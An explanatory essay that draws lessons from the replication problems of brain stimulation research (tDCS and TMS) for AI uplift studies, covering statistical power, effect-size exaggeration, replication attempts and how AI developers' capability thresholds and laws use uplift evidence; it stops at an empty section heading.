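# Lessons from the brain stimulation replication crisis for studies of AI uplift

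## Brain stimulation experiments and AI uplift studies

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) and transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) alter brain activity from outside the skull. Between about 2000 and 2015, researchers published hundreds of small experiments in which stimulation appeared to improve thinking or movement, but later experiments failed to reproduce many of those findings. Uplift studies, a newer kind of experiment, measure how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. The system is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some uplift studies concern ordinary work such as programming, while others concern dangerous tasks, especially those relevant to biological weapons, and AI companies and governments use the results when deciding how to release and regulate models.

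In both brain stimulation experiments and AI uplift studies, researchers give some people an aid, give comparable people an imitation of it or an alternative to it, set everyone the same task and compare the scores. Many of the same things can therefore go wrong in both. The stimulation literature is older, and its critics have had time to work out where it failed.

### Electric and magnetic stimulation

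In a tDCS session, the experimenter fixes two electrodes to the scalp, commonly rubber pads inside sponges soaked in salt water, and a small device passes a weak, constant current from one (the anode) to the other (the cathode). *Sham tDCS controls* (Ljubisavljevic, Basha and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical strength as 1 to 2 milliamperes, and sessions in the experiments it tabulates generally lasted 10 to 30 minutes. *Low intensity transcranial electric stimulation* (Antal, Bjekić and colleagues), a safety guideline for the field, puts the upper end of "low intensity" at 4 milliamperes and 60 minutes a day, but describes these figures as conventions, not formal safety limits.

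A current this weak slightly shifts the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which makes the neuron more or less likely to fire when it receives signals from other cells, but does not make it fire by itself. Antal and colleagues trace the modern wave of research to experiments around 2000 in which tDCS raised or lowered the excitability of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, depending on the direction of the current. Greater excitability does not necessarily mean better memory or faster learning, and only experiments that measure performance can determine whether stimulation improves them.

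In TMS, the operator holds a coil against the head. A pulse of current through the coil, lasting less than a millisecond, creates a rapidly changing magnetic field. Skin and bone do not weaken this field, which induces an electric field in the tissue beneath. Siebner, Funke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain* that a strong enough pulse directly triggers nerve impulses, most plausibly at the end branches of axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a cell. The excitation then spreads to connected regions.

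To set the dose, the operator first places the coil over the part of the cortex that controls a hand or foot muscle and finds the weakest output that makes the muscle respond. The operator then moves the coil to the target. *Revisiting the Rotational Field TMS Method for Neurostimulation* describes this procedure. Depending on the experiment, the participant receives single pulses or trains of pulses, and a train can be as short as two seconds.

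Participants notice both treatments. Electric stimulation tingles or itches under the electrodes. A TMS pulse clicks loudly and taps the scalp. Siebner and colleagues warn that the noise and the stimulation of nerves outside the brain themselves produce brain responses. Participants who feel the stimulation may also try harder or become more confident. Researchers therefore compare real stimulation with sham stimulation, which is meant to feel the same without the active dose.

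In sham tDCS, the electrodes are attached as usual. The device raises the current over several seconds, which causes tingling, then lowers it and delivers little or no current for the rest of the session. In one experiment tabulated in a review by Ljubisavljevic and colleagues, 32 people each attended two sessions at least a day apart. The real session delivered 2 milliamperes for ten minutes, including the ramps up and down. In the sham session, the current rose for 30 seconds, stayed at full strength for 20 and fell for 30. The method assumes that participants cannot tell the sessions apart and that such a brief current has no notable effect on the cortex. The review also presents evidence against both assumptions.

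TMS is harder to imitate because the pulse is easy to notice. Experimenters may tilt the coil away from the head, use a dummy coil that clicks, or give real pulses to a region that should not matter for the task.

The claims for these techniques ranged widely. *Questionable science and reproducibility in electrical brain stimulation research*, a critical survey, lists stroke recovery, depression, food cravings and language learning among the things electrical stimulation was supposed to improve, and reports that the number of papers doubled to more than 3,000 in under three years. *Brain augmentation and neuroscience technologies*, a more favourable review, credits electric and magnetic stimulation with improving perception, learning, memory, attention and decision-making. Its examples include spotting threats in short virtual-reality clips and helping people with dyslexia to read, although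 the reading benefit seemed limited to particular skills such as recognising single words.

A memory experiment in *Theta Burst Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Fronto-Parietal Networks* is typical of the TMS claims. Participants received a two-second train of pulses just before they saw a list of words. They later recalled more words when the pulses had gone to the left prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, than to the top of the head. The advantage held even when 15 seconds separated the pulses from the words. The same paper reports that individual studies had found mixed results for stimulation given before, rather than during, working memory tasks.

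### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. To interpret an uplift figure, readers need to know what the comparison group could use, because the same model might help a beginner a great deal compared with a textbook, less compared with a search engine, and hardly at all compared with last year's model.

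A typical uplift study recruits volunteers and randomly assigns each one either to a group that works with the AI system or to a control group that works without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better, the cause is either the AI system or chance, provided the groups were otherwise treated the same. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit. Scorers grade the work against a fixed scheme, ideally without knowing who produced it, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

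AI uplift studies look at either ordinary work or dangerous tasks. In studies of ordinary work, participants can do the real task, such as writing software, drafting legal documents or answering customers, and researchers record how long the work took and how good it was. Studies of dangerous tasks use stand-ins, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. The stand-ins include knowledge questions, written plans that experts grade, and harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Readers must then judge how much the stand-in reveals about the danger, and allow for participants being students or professionals willing to join a study, not people intent on harm. Misuse studies are a large part of the field. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers about their uplift studies. Of the 16 studies discussed,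 seven bore in some way on worst-case misuse.

The word "uplift" presumes a benefit. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer for that reason, citing a trial by Becker and colleagues that did not find an increase in software developers' productivity. Uplift can be zero, or negative when people lose time on bad advice or stop checking their own work. Stimulation researchers had a similar habit of using the words "enhancement" and "augmentation".

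### Reading a table of results

A small invented trial shows how researchers turn successes and failures into a conclusion. Suppose 100 people attempt a task that they either complete or do not, with 50 in each group. (The size is realistic: the median study in the sample of Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants.)

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
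| Control group | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how sure anyone can be that it is real. Here, subtracting the success rates gives a difference of 20 percentage points. Dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it gives the risk ratio, 0.40 / 0.20 = 2.0. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event counted was usually an illness or a death. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio below 1 means that the AI group did worse. Success rates of 2% and 1% would also give a ratio of 2.0, so a careful author reports both rates beside it.

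Stimulation experiments more often recorded outcomes as scores than as successes or failures. For scores, the usual effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If one group recalls 12 words on average and the other 11, and the standard deviation is 2 words, the effect size is 0.5.

Chance alone could produce a gap between two groups of 50. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system in truth made no difference. On that supposition the best guess for everyone's success rate is the overall one, 30 out of 100, or 0.30. The standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by luck, is then

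√(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.0917.

The observed gap of 0.20 is 0.20 / 0.0917 = 2.18 standard errors away from zero. If the AI system made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2.9% of the time, so p = 0.029. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so this result is significant. That doesn't mean there is a 2.9% chance that the AI system is useless, because the calculation assumes from the start that it is.

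A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For a risk ratio the calculation uses logarithms, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. The natural logarithm of 2.0 is 0.6931, and its standard error is

√(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) = √0.11 = 0.3317.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.6931 ± 0.6501, or 0.043 to 1.343. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 3.83. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

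The trial's result is therefore statistically significant, and its headline is that AI doubles the success rate, but its data are compatible with anything from almost no uplift to nearly a fourfold increase. The result is also fragile. If a stricter scorer had failed three of the 20 successes in the AI group, that group's success rate would have fallen to 34% and the risk ratio to 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 3.34. The p-value would have risen to 0.11, and the trial would have found no significant effect.

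### How uplift results enter decisions

AI developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to or recommend stronger safeguards. Uplift studies are among the most direct evidence that a model has reached a threshold, because several thresholds effectively describe what a person could do with the model but not without it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons and applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier,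 so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has changed its thresholds over time. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs, and it revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026.

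OpenAI calls its equivalent level High. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 definition: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Under that version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at this level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. The text may have changed since, because Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still used the label that November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

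None of these definitions contains a number. "Significantly" and "meaningful" don't settle whether a risk ratio of 2.0 would be enough, especially one with an interval from 1.04 to 3.83. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies also define uplift against older baselines. OpenAI's 2025 definition uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A control group that searches the web in 2026 sees AI-written answers at the top of the page, which is more help than either baseline allows. A trial against present-day search will therefore tend to understate uplift as the companies define it.

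Legislators have mostly required evaluation and disclosure without prescribing a method. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists human uplift studies among the suitable evaluation methods and leaves developers to define their own risk tiers.

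SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The routes it covers include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The law is less exact about evidence and sets no minimum size of uplift. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, so the same trial may have to provide evidence under both definitions.

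Four problems from the brain stimulation literature could also make the results of AI uplift studies unreliable. Small samples give estimates that vary widely between trials, and the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect. Flexible outcomes and analyses let researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the data. Blinding fails when participants or scorers work out who received the real treatment, and their expectations can then alter the scores. Finally, some trials are never published, and their results may be the reason.

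## How the evidence for brain stimulation weakened

### Early successes

In 2005, Fregni and colleagues gave tDCS to 15 healthy volunteers and tested their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The test was a three-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and respond whenever the current item matches the one three places earlier. The volunteers performed better with the anode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, and the difference was statistically significant. The finding made physiological sense, because this region takes part in working memory and anodal current tends to make neurons more excitable. *Does Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Improve Healthy Working Memory?* (Mancuso, Ilieva and colleagues, 2016) describes the small studies that followed, in both patients and healthy people.

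The literature then grew quickly. *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) modulation of picture naming and word reading* (Westwood and Romani, 2017) counts a few dozen tDCS papers in the early 2000s and several thousand in the decade before the review. *Electrified minds*, another review from this period, also lists balance and emotion among the functions that stimulation had reportedly changed.

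Early reviews were encouraging, partly because of how the reviewers chose their data. Jacobson and colleagues examined 34 cognitive studies in 2012 and found that anodal stimulation improved performance in 81% of them, while cathodal stimulation impaired it in 47%. They wanted to know whether the two directions of current have opposite effects, so they left out null results and results that contradicted this assumption. When a study reported several effects, they used the largest. For language production in healthy people, Westwood and Romani found that three of the four studies in the review were positive, but that the review had left out 26 negative effects.

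### The 2015 review

Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015), in *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations*, tried to pool everything that different laboratories had measured in comparable ways. They searched PubMed on June 12, 2014, found 1,156 papers on tDCS, and kept 417 after reading the abstracts. From these they kept experiments that compared real with sham stimulation in healthy adults aged 18 to 50. If an experiment ran over several days, they used only the first day.

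Horvath and colleagues' most disputed rule was to include an outcome only if at least two research groups had studied it with the active electrode in the same place and the same timing of stimulation relative to the task. They wanted to be sure they were measuring the effect of tDCS and not some peculiarity of one laboratory's equipment or procedure. The rule excluded a great deal of data. Neuroskeptic (2015), in *The trouble with tDCS?*, puts the number of excluded articles at 176.

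For each experiment, they calculated the difference between real and sham stimulation in standard deviations. They first combined experiments that used the same task, current density and position for the second electrode, then relaxed the requirements on current density and the second electrode. For memory, they also combined different tasks that draw on the same ability. They found no significant effect of tDCS in any of the 59 resulting analyses.

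Some of the pooled estimates were close to zero, such as the effect on picture-naming speed (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.48). Others suggested a benefit. When Horvath and colleagues combined all the n-back tasks that participants did after anodal stimulation, accuracy rose by 0.29 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.60, p = 0.065). These data do not exclude a true effect of 0.3, which would be a respectable improvement in memory.

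Results also varied widely between individual experiments. In one, with 16 participants, anodal stimulation improved word recognition by 3.00 standard deviations, an extremely rare gain in psychology. Two comparisons from another laboratory, with 18 participants each, gave −0.17 and 0.27. The pooled result was 1.03, with an interval from −0.87 to 2.94, which is too wide to support any conclusion. Horvath and colleagues acknowledged that the data were thin. Of the 50 outcomes that two groups had studied, 35 rested on only two or three papers, and for 25 of those 35, at least one paper pointed towards improvement and another towards impairment.

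The review showed that after some 15 years of research and more than a thousand papers, there were hardly any cognitive effects of tDCS that two laboratories had measured in the same way and both found. This lack of replication does not establish that a single session of tDCS has no effect on thinking.

### What the critics got right

The replies came within months. In *On the use of meta-analysis in neuromodulatory non-invasive brain stimulation* (2015), Nitsche, Bikson and Bestmann objected to pooling experiments that differed by design. The effect of tDCS depends on electrode position, current strength and what the participant is doing, and a stronger current does not always have a larger effect, so averaging across different protocols could hide real effects. They also objected to discarding data, arguing that reviewers should keep every study and include the differences between protocols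 in the statistical model to find out which ones matter. They called the attempt to decide whether stimulation "works" at all "more politics than science".

Nitsche and colleagues' objection that the review combined unlike protocols applies in part to its later stages, but much less to the stage at which Horvath and colleagues combined only closely matched experiments. They found no effect at that stage either, though they often had just two experiments to combine. The alternative that Nitsche and colleagues proposed needs far more data than existed, since two or three experiments are too few to estimate the influence of current strength, electrode position and timing. And if small changes in the protocol can abolish or reverse an effect, as their defence implies, then the original reports are a poor guide to what will happen in the next laboratory.

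Price and Hamilton went through the review's figures and disputed particular choices. In a published reply, Horvath conceded one error: the review had counted 45 people in a sham group that had shrunk to 39 after exclusions. Correcting it left the estimate at 0.04 and slightly widened the interval. Price and Hamilton had also questioned why the review used only one of five blocks of trials from an experiment on language learning. When Horvath included all five, the effect in that experiment fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Horvath agreed that there were few comparable studies, and said that this was why the paper was labelled a quantitative review and not a meta-analysis. The objections exposed some loose reporting, but answering them did not reveal an effect.

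Westwood and Romani point out a more serious flaw in how Horvath and colleagues, like several other reviewers, calculated effect sizes. Most tDCS experiments test each person with both real and sham stimulation, so that the large differences between individuals cancel out. These reviewers treated the data as if different people had received the real and the sham stimulation, which exaggerates the uncertainty.

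One three-back experiment with 15 participants shows how much. Horvath and colleagues list its effect on accuracy as 0.31, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.03. The standard formula for two separate groups of 15 reproduces those figures:

√(2/15 + 0.31²/60) = 0.367, and 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.367 runs from −0.41 to 1.03.

Suppose instead that the same 15 people produced both sets of scores, and that the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, meaning that people who did well in one session mostly did well in the other. The formula for paired scores then gives

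√((1/15 + 0.31²/30) × 2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.167, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.64.

The interval is less than half as wide. Separate groups would have to be nearly five times as large to achieve the same precision. The real correlation may have been higher or lower, but the error clearly made significant results harder to find. The 59 null results fit this explanation. Even if tDCS did nothing, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about three significant results in 59 independent analyses by chance. The analyses overlap, so the absence of any significant results is only weak evidence that the intervals were too wide.

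Both this objection and the complaint about discarded data are valid. Two later reviews help show whether the effects reappear under a better analysis.

Mancuso and colleagues tried to give tDCS a fairer test on working memory. They included tasks that only one laboratory had used, obtained missing figures from nine of the 12 researchers they contacted, and dropped easy versions of the n-back task that place little demand on memory. They also fixed rules in advance for choosing one outcome per study, since a reviewer who can choose freely between speed and accuracy can bias the result. The 31 articles they analysed showed a small but significant benefit when people practised memory tasks with stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex. Stimulation of that region without training also appeared to help, but the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias, which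 arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. Stimulation at two other sites, on the right side of the brain, had no significant effect.

Westwood and Romani pooled 14 papers on naming pictures and reading words aloud, using the correct formula for each design. They found no significant overall effect across 96 experimental conditions. Timing and duration seemed to matter a little, but oddly, sessions shorter than 15 minutes had stronger effects than longer ones.

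A favourable meta-analysis by Price and colleagues, also from 2015, covered eight studies of verbal fluency and word learning and found effect sizes of roughly 0.5. According to Westwood and Romani, its significant results seemed to depend on two studies with exceptionally large effects, and other researchers have had trouble replicating one of them. The critics were right about much of the method, but their evidence for the larger claim that one session of tDCS reliably improves cognition in healthy people remained weak.

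A separate dispute concerned the physiological effects of tDCS. Horvath, Forte and Carter had published a companion paper, *Evidence that transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) generates little-to-no reliable neurophysiologic effect* (2015), which reviewed measures such as brain waves and blood flow. The only effect they accepted as reliable was on motor evoked potentials, the muscle twitches that a TMS pulse to the motor cortex produces. Antal led the reply to this paper, *Conceptual and Procedural Shortcomings of the Systematic Review* (2015), which is sometimes mistaken for a reply to the review of cognition.

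### Repeating the experiments

Pooling old experiments cannot fix their flaws, so some researchers ran new ones. One of the largest effects in the 2015 review came from a risk-taking experiment in which 10 people earned money by pumping up a balloon on a screen and could lose it if the balloon burst. Stimulation appeared to make them more cautious by 2.95 standard deviations. Russo, Twyman and Wallace, in *When You Can, Scale Up*, later used the balloon task in a much larger study and found no effect. Westwood, Olson and colleagues (2017), in *Limits to tDCS effects in language*, ran four experiments on naming and reading and found no difference between real and sham stimulation. Each of those experiments had only 17 to 20 participants, as few as many of the positive ones, and could easily have missed a modest effect.

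A replication by a University of Amsterdam group is more informative, because the group was testing its own earlier finding and compared the two results in several ways. Both studies measured the attentional blink. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of letters, people usually report the first but often miss the second if it follows within about half a second. With a longer gap, they report both. The size of the blink is how much less accurately people report the second target after a short gap than after a long one.

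In the original experiment, London and Slagter gave 34 people anodal stimulation in one session and cathodal stimulation in another. On average, tDCS did not change the blink, but an exploratory analysis suggested that it affected individuals in opposite ways. People whose blink shrank during anodal stimulation tended to have a larger blink during cathodal stimulation, and vice versa. The correlation between the two changes was −0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to −0.12 and a p-value of 0.009. The idea was attractive because it could explain why group averages so often showed no effect.

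In *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, Reteig, Newman and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 40 people, in the same place and with the same electrode positions and current (1 milliampere for 20 minutes). Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which direction the current ran. Each participant watched streams of 15 letters, each shown for about 92 milliseconds, and typed the two targets, one red and one green. The attentional blink was obvious in the results. Before the current was turned on, for example, participants in the group that received anodal stimulation first caught the second target about 83% of the time after a long gap and 40% after a short one.

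The correlation was now 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33 and a p-value of 0.90. A nonsignificant result can follow a significant one by chance, even when an effect is real, so Reteig and colleagues used five further methods to compare the studies.

The first analysis was an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin set in advance. The margin was the correlation that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which for 34 people is 0.27 in either direction. If the true effect is weaker than that, the original study was too small to find it reliably, whatever its p-value. The new correlation was significantly less negative than −0.27, but the result only narrowly reached significance (p = 0.038).

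A 95% prediction interval is the range in which a repeat result should fall 95% of the time if the studies differ only by chance. The interval for the original correlation ran from −0.82 to −0.05. The new result fell outside it, even though the interval covered most negative values.

Reteig and colleagues also calculated that the new data were 9.66 times as probable if the correlation was zero as if it matched the original estimate, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Combining the two studies' correlations, with more weight for the larger study, gave −0.20, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.04. Merging the records of all 74 participants gave −0.18.

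The agreement between these five methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all draw on the same two small experiments. The two studies also differed slightly in the lengths of the gaps they used, and the original used saline where the new study used conductive paste. Reteig and colleagues say that one replication is not enough to dismiss the first result. It is fair to conclude that the evidence for the correlation is now very weak, and that an exploratory finding from 34 people should never have carried much weight.

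Reteig and colleagues also found a complicated interaction between the type of current, the stage of the session, the gap between targets and the order of the sessions (p = 0.002). A team looking for a positive result could have based a paper on it. Reteig and colleagues attributed it mostly to learning across sessions, and noted that the largest difference between the anodal and cathodal sessions was present before stimulation began.

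By then other researchers were investigating why such findings arose. Minarik and colleagues studied sample size. Others surveyed researchers about their analyses, examined the pattern of published p-values, and tested whether people can tell sham stimulation from real stimulation.

### What has held up

Stimulation does have physical effects. A TMS pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch visibly, and even Horvath and colleagues accepted that tDCS alters the size of those twitches. It is still doubtful whether such changes in excitability affect performance.

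Later meta-analyses of individual tasks mostly give small estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation on cognitive functioning in brain disorders* (2020) reports that tDCS had an effect of 0.14 on verbal fluency, from nine studies with 399 people, and 0.05 on verbal learning, from 18 studies with 550 people. Neither effect was significant, and TMS did no better overall. TMS appeared to improve verbal learning after stroke, with an effect of 0.68 in three studies with 64 people, but the difference between stroke and other disorders disappeared when the reviewers removed one outlying study.

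*The therapeutic efficacy of transcranial direct current stimulation in managing Alzheimer's disease* (2026) found an effect on language of 0.22 across ten trials, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.44. This result is borderline significant and could reflect a modest benefit. *Cognitive potency and safety of tDCS treatment for major depressive disorder* (2024) found that a course of tDCS had no advantage over sham on any of eight cognitive outcomes, though the reviewers warn that the samples may have been too small to reveal one.

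Many researchers now explain the mixed results by differences between people and protocols. *Sex Does Matter!* (Chmiel, Stępień-Słodkowska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of sex differences in the response to tDCS. Part of its case is physically plausible, since in computer models of the head the same device settings can produce different electric fields in women and men. The behavioural evidence is harder to interpret because the differences vary with the electrode positions, the current, the task and sometimes the phase of the menstrual cycle. Chmiel and colleagues suggest that stimulation can have real effects on some members of a group even when the result for the whole group is null. London and Slagter had offered a similar explanation for the attentional blink, and it failed its first direct test. A researcher who examines enough subgroups will find one that seems to respond,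 so each of these claims needs a new experiment that specifies the subgroup in advance.

### The depression trials

Stimulation has its best practical record in treating depression. US regulators first cleared a TMS device for depression in 2008. The evidence for tDCS is less settled, and two of the most prominent recent trials reached opposite conclusions.

Burkhardt and colleagues published the German trial DepressionDC in *The Lancet* in 2023. In the trial, 160 adults already taking a common type of antidepressant received 24 half-hour sessions of either real tDCS at 2 milliamperes or sham tDCS over six weeks. Scores on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms fell by 8.2 points with real stimulation and 8.0 with sham. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 2.9 points.

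In 2024, Woodham and colleagues reported a trial in *Nature Medicine* in which 174 participants wore a headset at home over ten weeks, with remote supervision. Some of them were taking antidepressants. On a different symptom scale, scores fell by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 with sham, and the confidence interval for the difference was 0.5 to 4.0.

The two trials disagree less than the headlines suggest. Dividing each interval by the standard deviation of participants' improvements puts both trials on a common scale. The DepressionDC interval then runs from a harm of about 0.3 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.35, and the home trial's runs from a benefit of about 0.1 to one of about 0.65. A true benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit both.

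Other explanations are possible. The home trial offered more sessions over a longer period, and antidepressants may have left less room for improvement in DepressionDC. Participants at home may also have worked out which treatment they were getting, and hope alone can improve depression scores. The sham groups in both trials improved a great deal, so the current did not cause most of the recovery that a patient or doctor would notice. Chmiel and colleagues describe the wider literature on depression as mixed, with a modest average benefit.

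Regulators may approve a treatment with a modest benefit when its risks are low. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a home tDCS headset for depression from Flow Neuroscience, whose device Woodham and colleagues had tested. The approval covers weeks of repeated treatment for people with depression and does not support the older claim that a single session improves thinking in healthy people.

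## Small samples and exaggerated effects

London and Slagter's attentional-blink correlation came from only 34 people and disappeared in the replication. An effect can shrink like this even if nobody made a mistake. Chance moves a small study's estimate far up or down, and the estimates it moves away from zero are the ones that reach significance and attract attention.

### Why significant results overshoot

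Power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. A study can have high power for a large effect but low power for a small one, so a power figure means little without the effect size it assumes.

Take an experiment in which 20 people receive real stimulation and 20 others receive sham. Suppose that stimulation truly improves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about what Horvath and colleagues estimated for accuracy on n-back tasks. In units of standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

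√(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.316.

A difference is significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, so the observed effect must be at least about 0.63. (The normal approximation gives 0.62, and the t-test, which accounts for the small groups, gives 0.64.) The true effect is slightly less than one standard error from zero, so the result is significant only if chance adds about one more standard error. This happens about 15% of the time, which means the experiment has about 15% power and misses a real effect in the other 85% of cases.

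The 15% of experiments that reach significance mislead in a different way, by exaggerating the effect. An accurate estimate of 0.3 cannot be significant in an experiment this small, so nearly all of the significant estimates are 0.63 or more, at least twice the true effect. The significant positive estimates average 0.79, which is 0.49, or just over one and a half standard errors, above the true effect. The average of all the experiments, significant or not, would be 0.3, so the exaggeration comes entirely from looking only at the significant ones.

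It fades as the groups grow. For a true effect of 0.3:

| People per group | Power | Average significant positive estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0.79 | 2.6 times |
| 50 | 32% | 0.52 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 56% | 0.40 | 1.3 times |
| 175 | 80% | 0.34 | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, called the figure in the last column the exaggeration ratio. They put it at 1.12 for a study with 80% power, the usual target in public health research, and found that it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. When power is below about 10%, significant results also point in the wrong direction fairly often.

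A large sample can still be too small for its purpose. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared to be 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth are about 1 point. If the true difference was 1 point, a statistically significant estimate from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

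Statisticians disagree more about how to use these ratios than about the arithmetic. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, would rather teach researchers the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that can be significant (0.63 in the example above). Gelman replied that the ratios are useful wherever people select results for significance. *Do "underpowered" tests "exaggerate" population effects?* (2022) accepts that an estimate exaggerates when there is good evidence that the true effect is smaller. The ratio depends on the true effect assumed, and is 2.6 for an effect of 0.3 but only about 1.2 for an effect of 0.8. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study, for example from a review of the literature.

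*Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) found that the average power of neuroscience studies was very low. *Power-up*, a later reanalysis, gives the median as 21% and describes the considerable debate that followed *Power failure*. At 21% power, a statistically significant estimate is on average about 2.2 times the size of the true effect. Effects have shrunk in roughly this way in large replication projects in psychology. In one project, cited in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020), the average effect size fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, though low power may not be the only cause.

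Exaggerated estimates also lead researchers to make their next study too small. A researcher who believed the estimate of 0.79 would calculate that 27 people per group were enough for 80% power. If the true effect was 0.3, the new study would have only about 19% power and would probably miss it. *Examining the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation on human episodic memory* gives this as a possible explanation for its own results. Its sample was large enough to detect the effect reported in an earlier experiment, but the true effect may have been smaller.

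### Minarik's reaction-time experiment

Minarik, Berger and colleagues (2016) showed the same thing with real data in *The Importance of Sample Size for Reproducibility of tDCS Effects*. They preregistered an experiment with 75 healthy young volunteers and randomly assigned 38 to anodal and 37 to cathodal stimulation of the left motor cortex, at 1 milliampere for eight minutes. The volunteers pressed one button when a diamond flashed on a screen and another when a square did. They did 120 trials before stimulation and 120 during it, and the outcome was the change in each person's median reaction time.

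The anodal group sped up more than the cathodal group, by 0.45 standard deviations (p = 0.03). As planned, Minarik and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. They did not include a sham group because they expected the contrast between anodal and cathodal current to be the largest available. The experiment therefore can't show whether either current differs from no current.

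Minarik and colleagues then drew 500 random subsamples from their volunteers at each of a series of sample sizes from 12 to 68, and repeated the test on each subsample. With 12 people, 15.4% of the subsamples gave a significant result, and two of the 500 gave a significant result in the wrong direction. The share of significant subsamples stayed below 20% with up to 20 people, a common size in the field, and was only 51% with 60 people.

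The average effect across all 500 subsamples stayed near 0.45 at every sample size. Among the significant subsamples alone, the average was very large when samples were small and fell as they grew. With six people per group, an effect has to exceed about 1.05 to be significant in a one-tailed test, so every significant result at that size was more than double the full-sample effect. Minarik and colleagues report hearing from other researchers that only about one in five small tDCS experiments finds the predicted effect. This is the rate to expect if the effect were real and similar in size to theirs.

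The demonstration treats the 75 volunteers as the whole population, but the effect measured in them is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.9. Minarik and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.6 when they calculated that they needed 72 people. An effect of 0.45 would have required about 124, and their actual sample had roughly 61% power to detect an effect that size. Their advice to plan future studies on effects between 0.4 and 0.5 may therefore still be optimistic, especially for thinking and memory, where they expected tDCS to be less consistent than in the motor system.

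### The size of uplift studies

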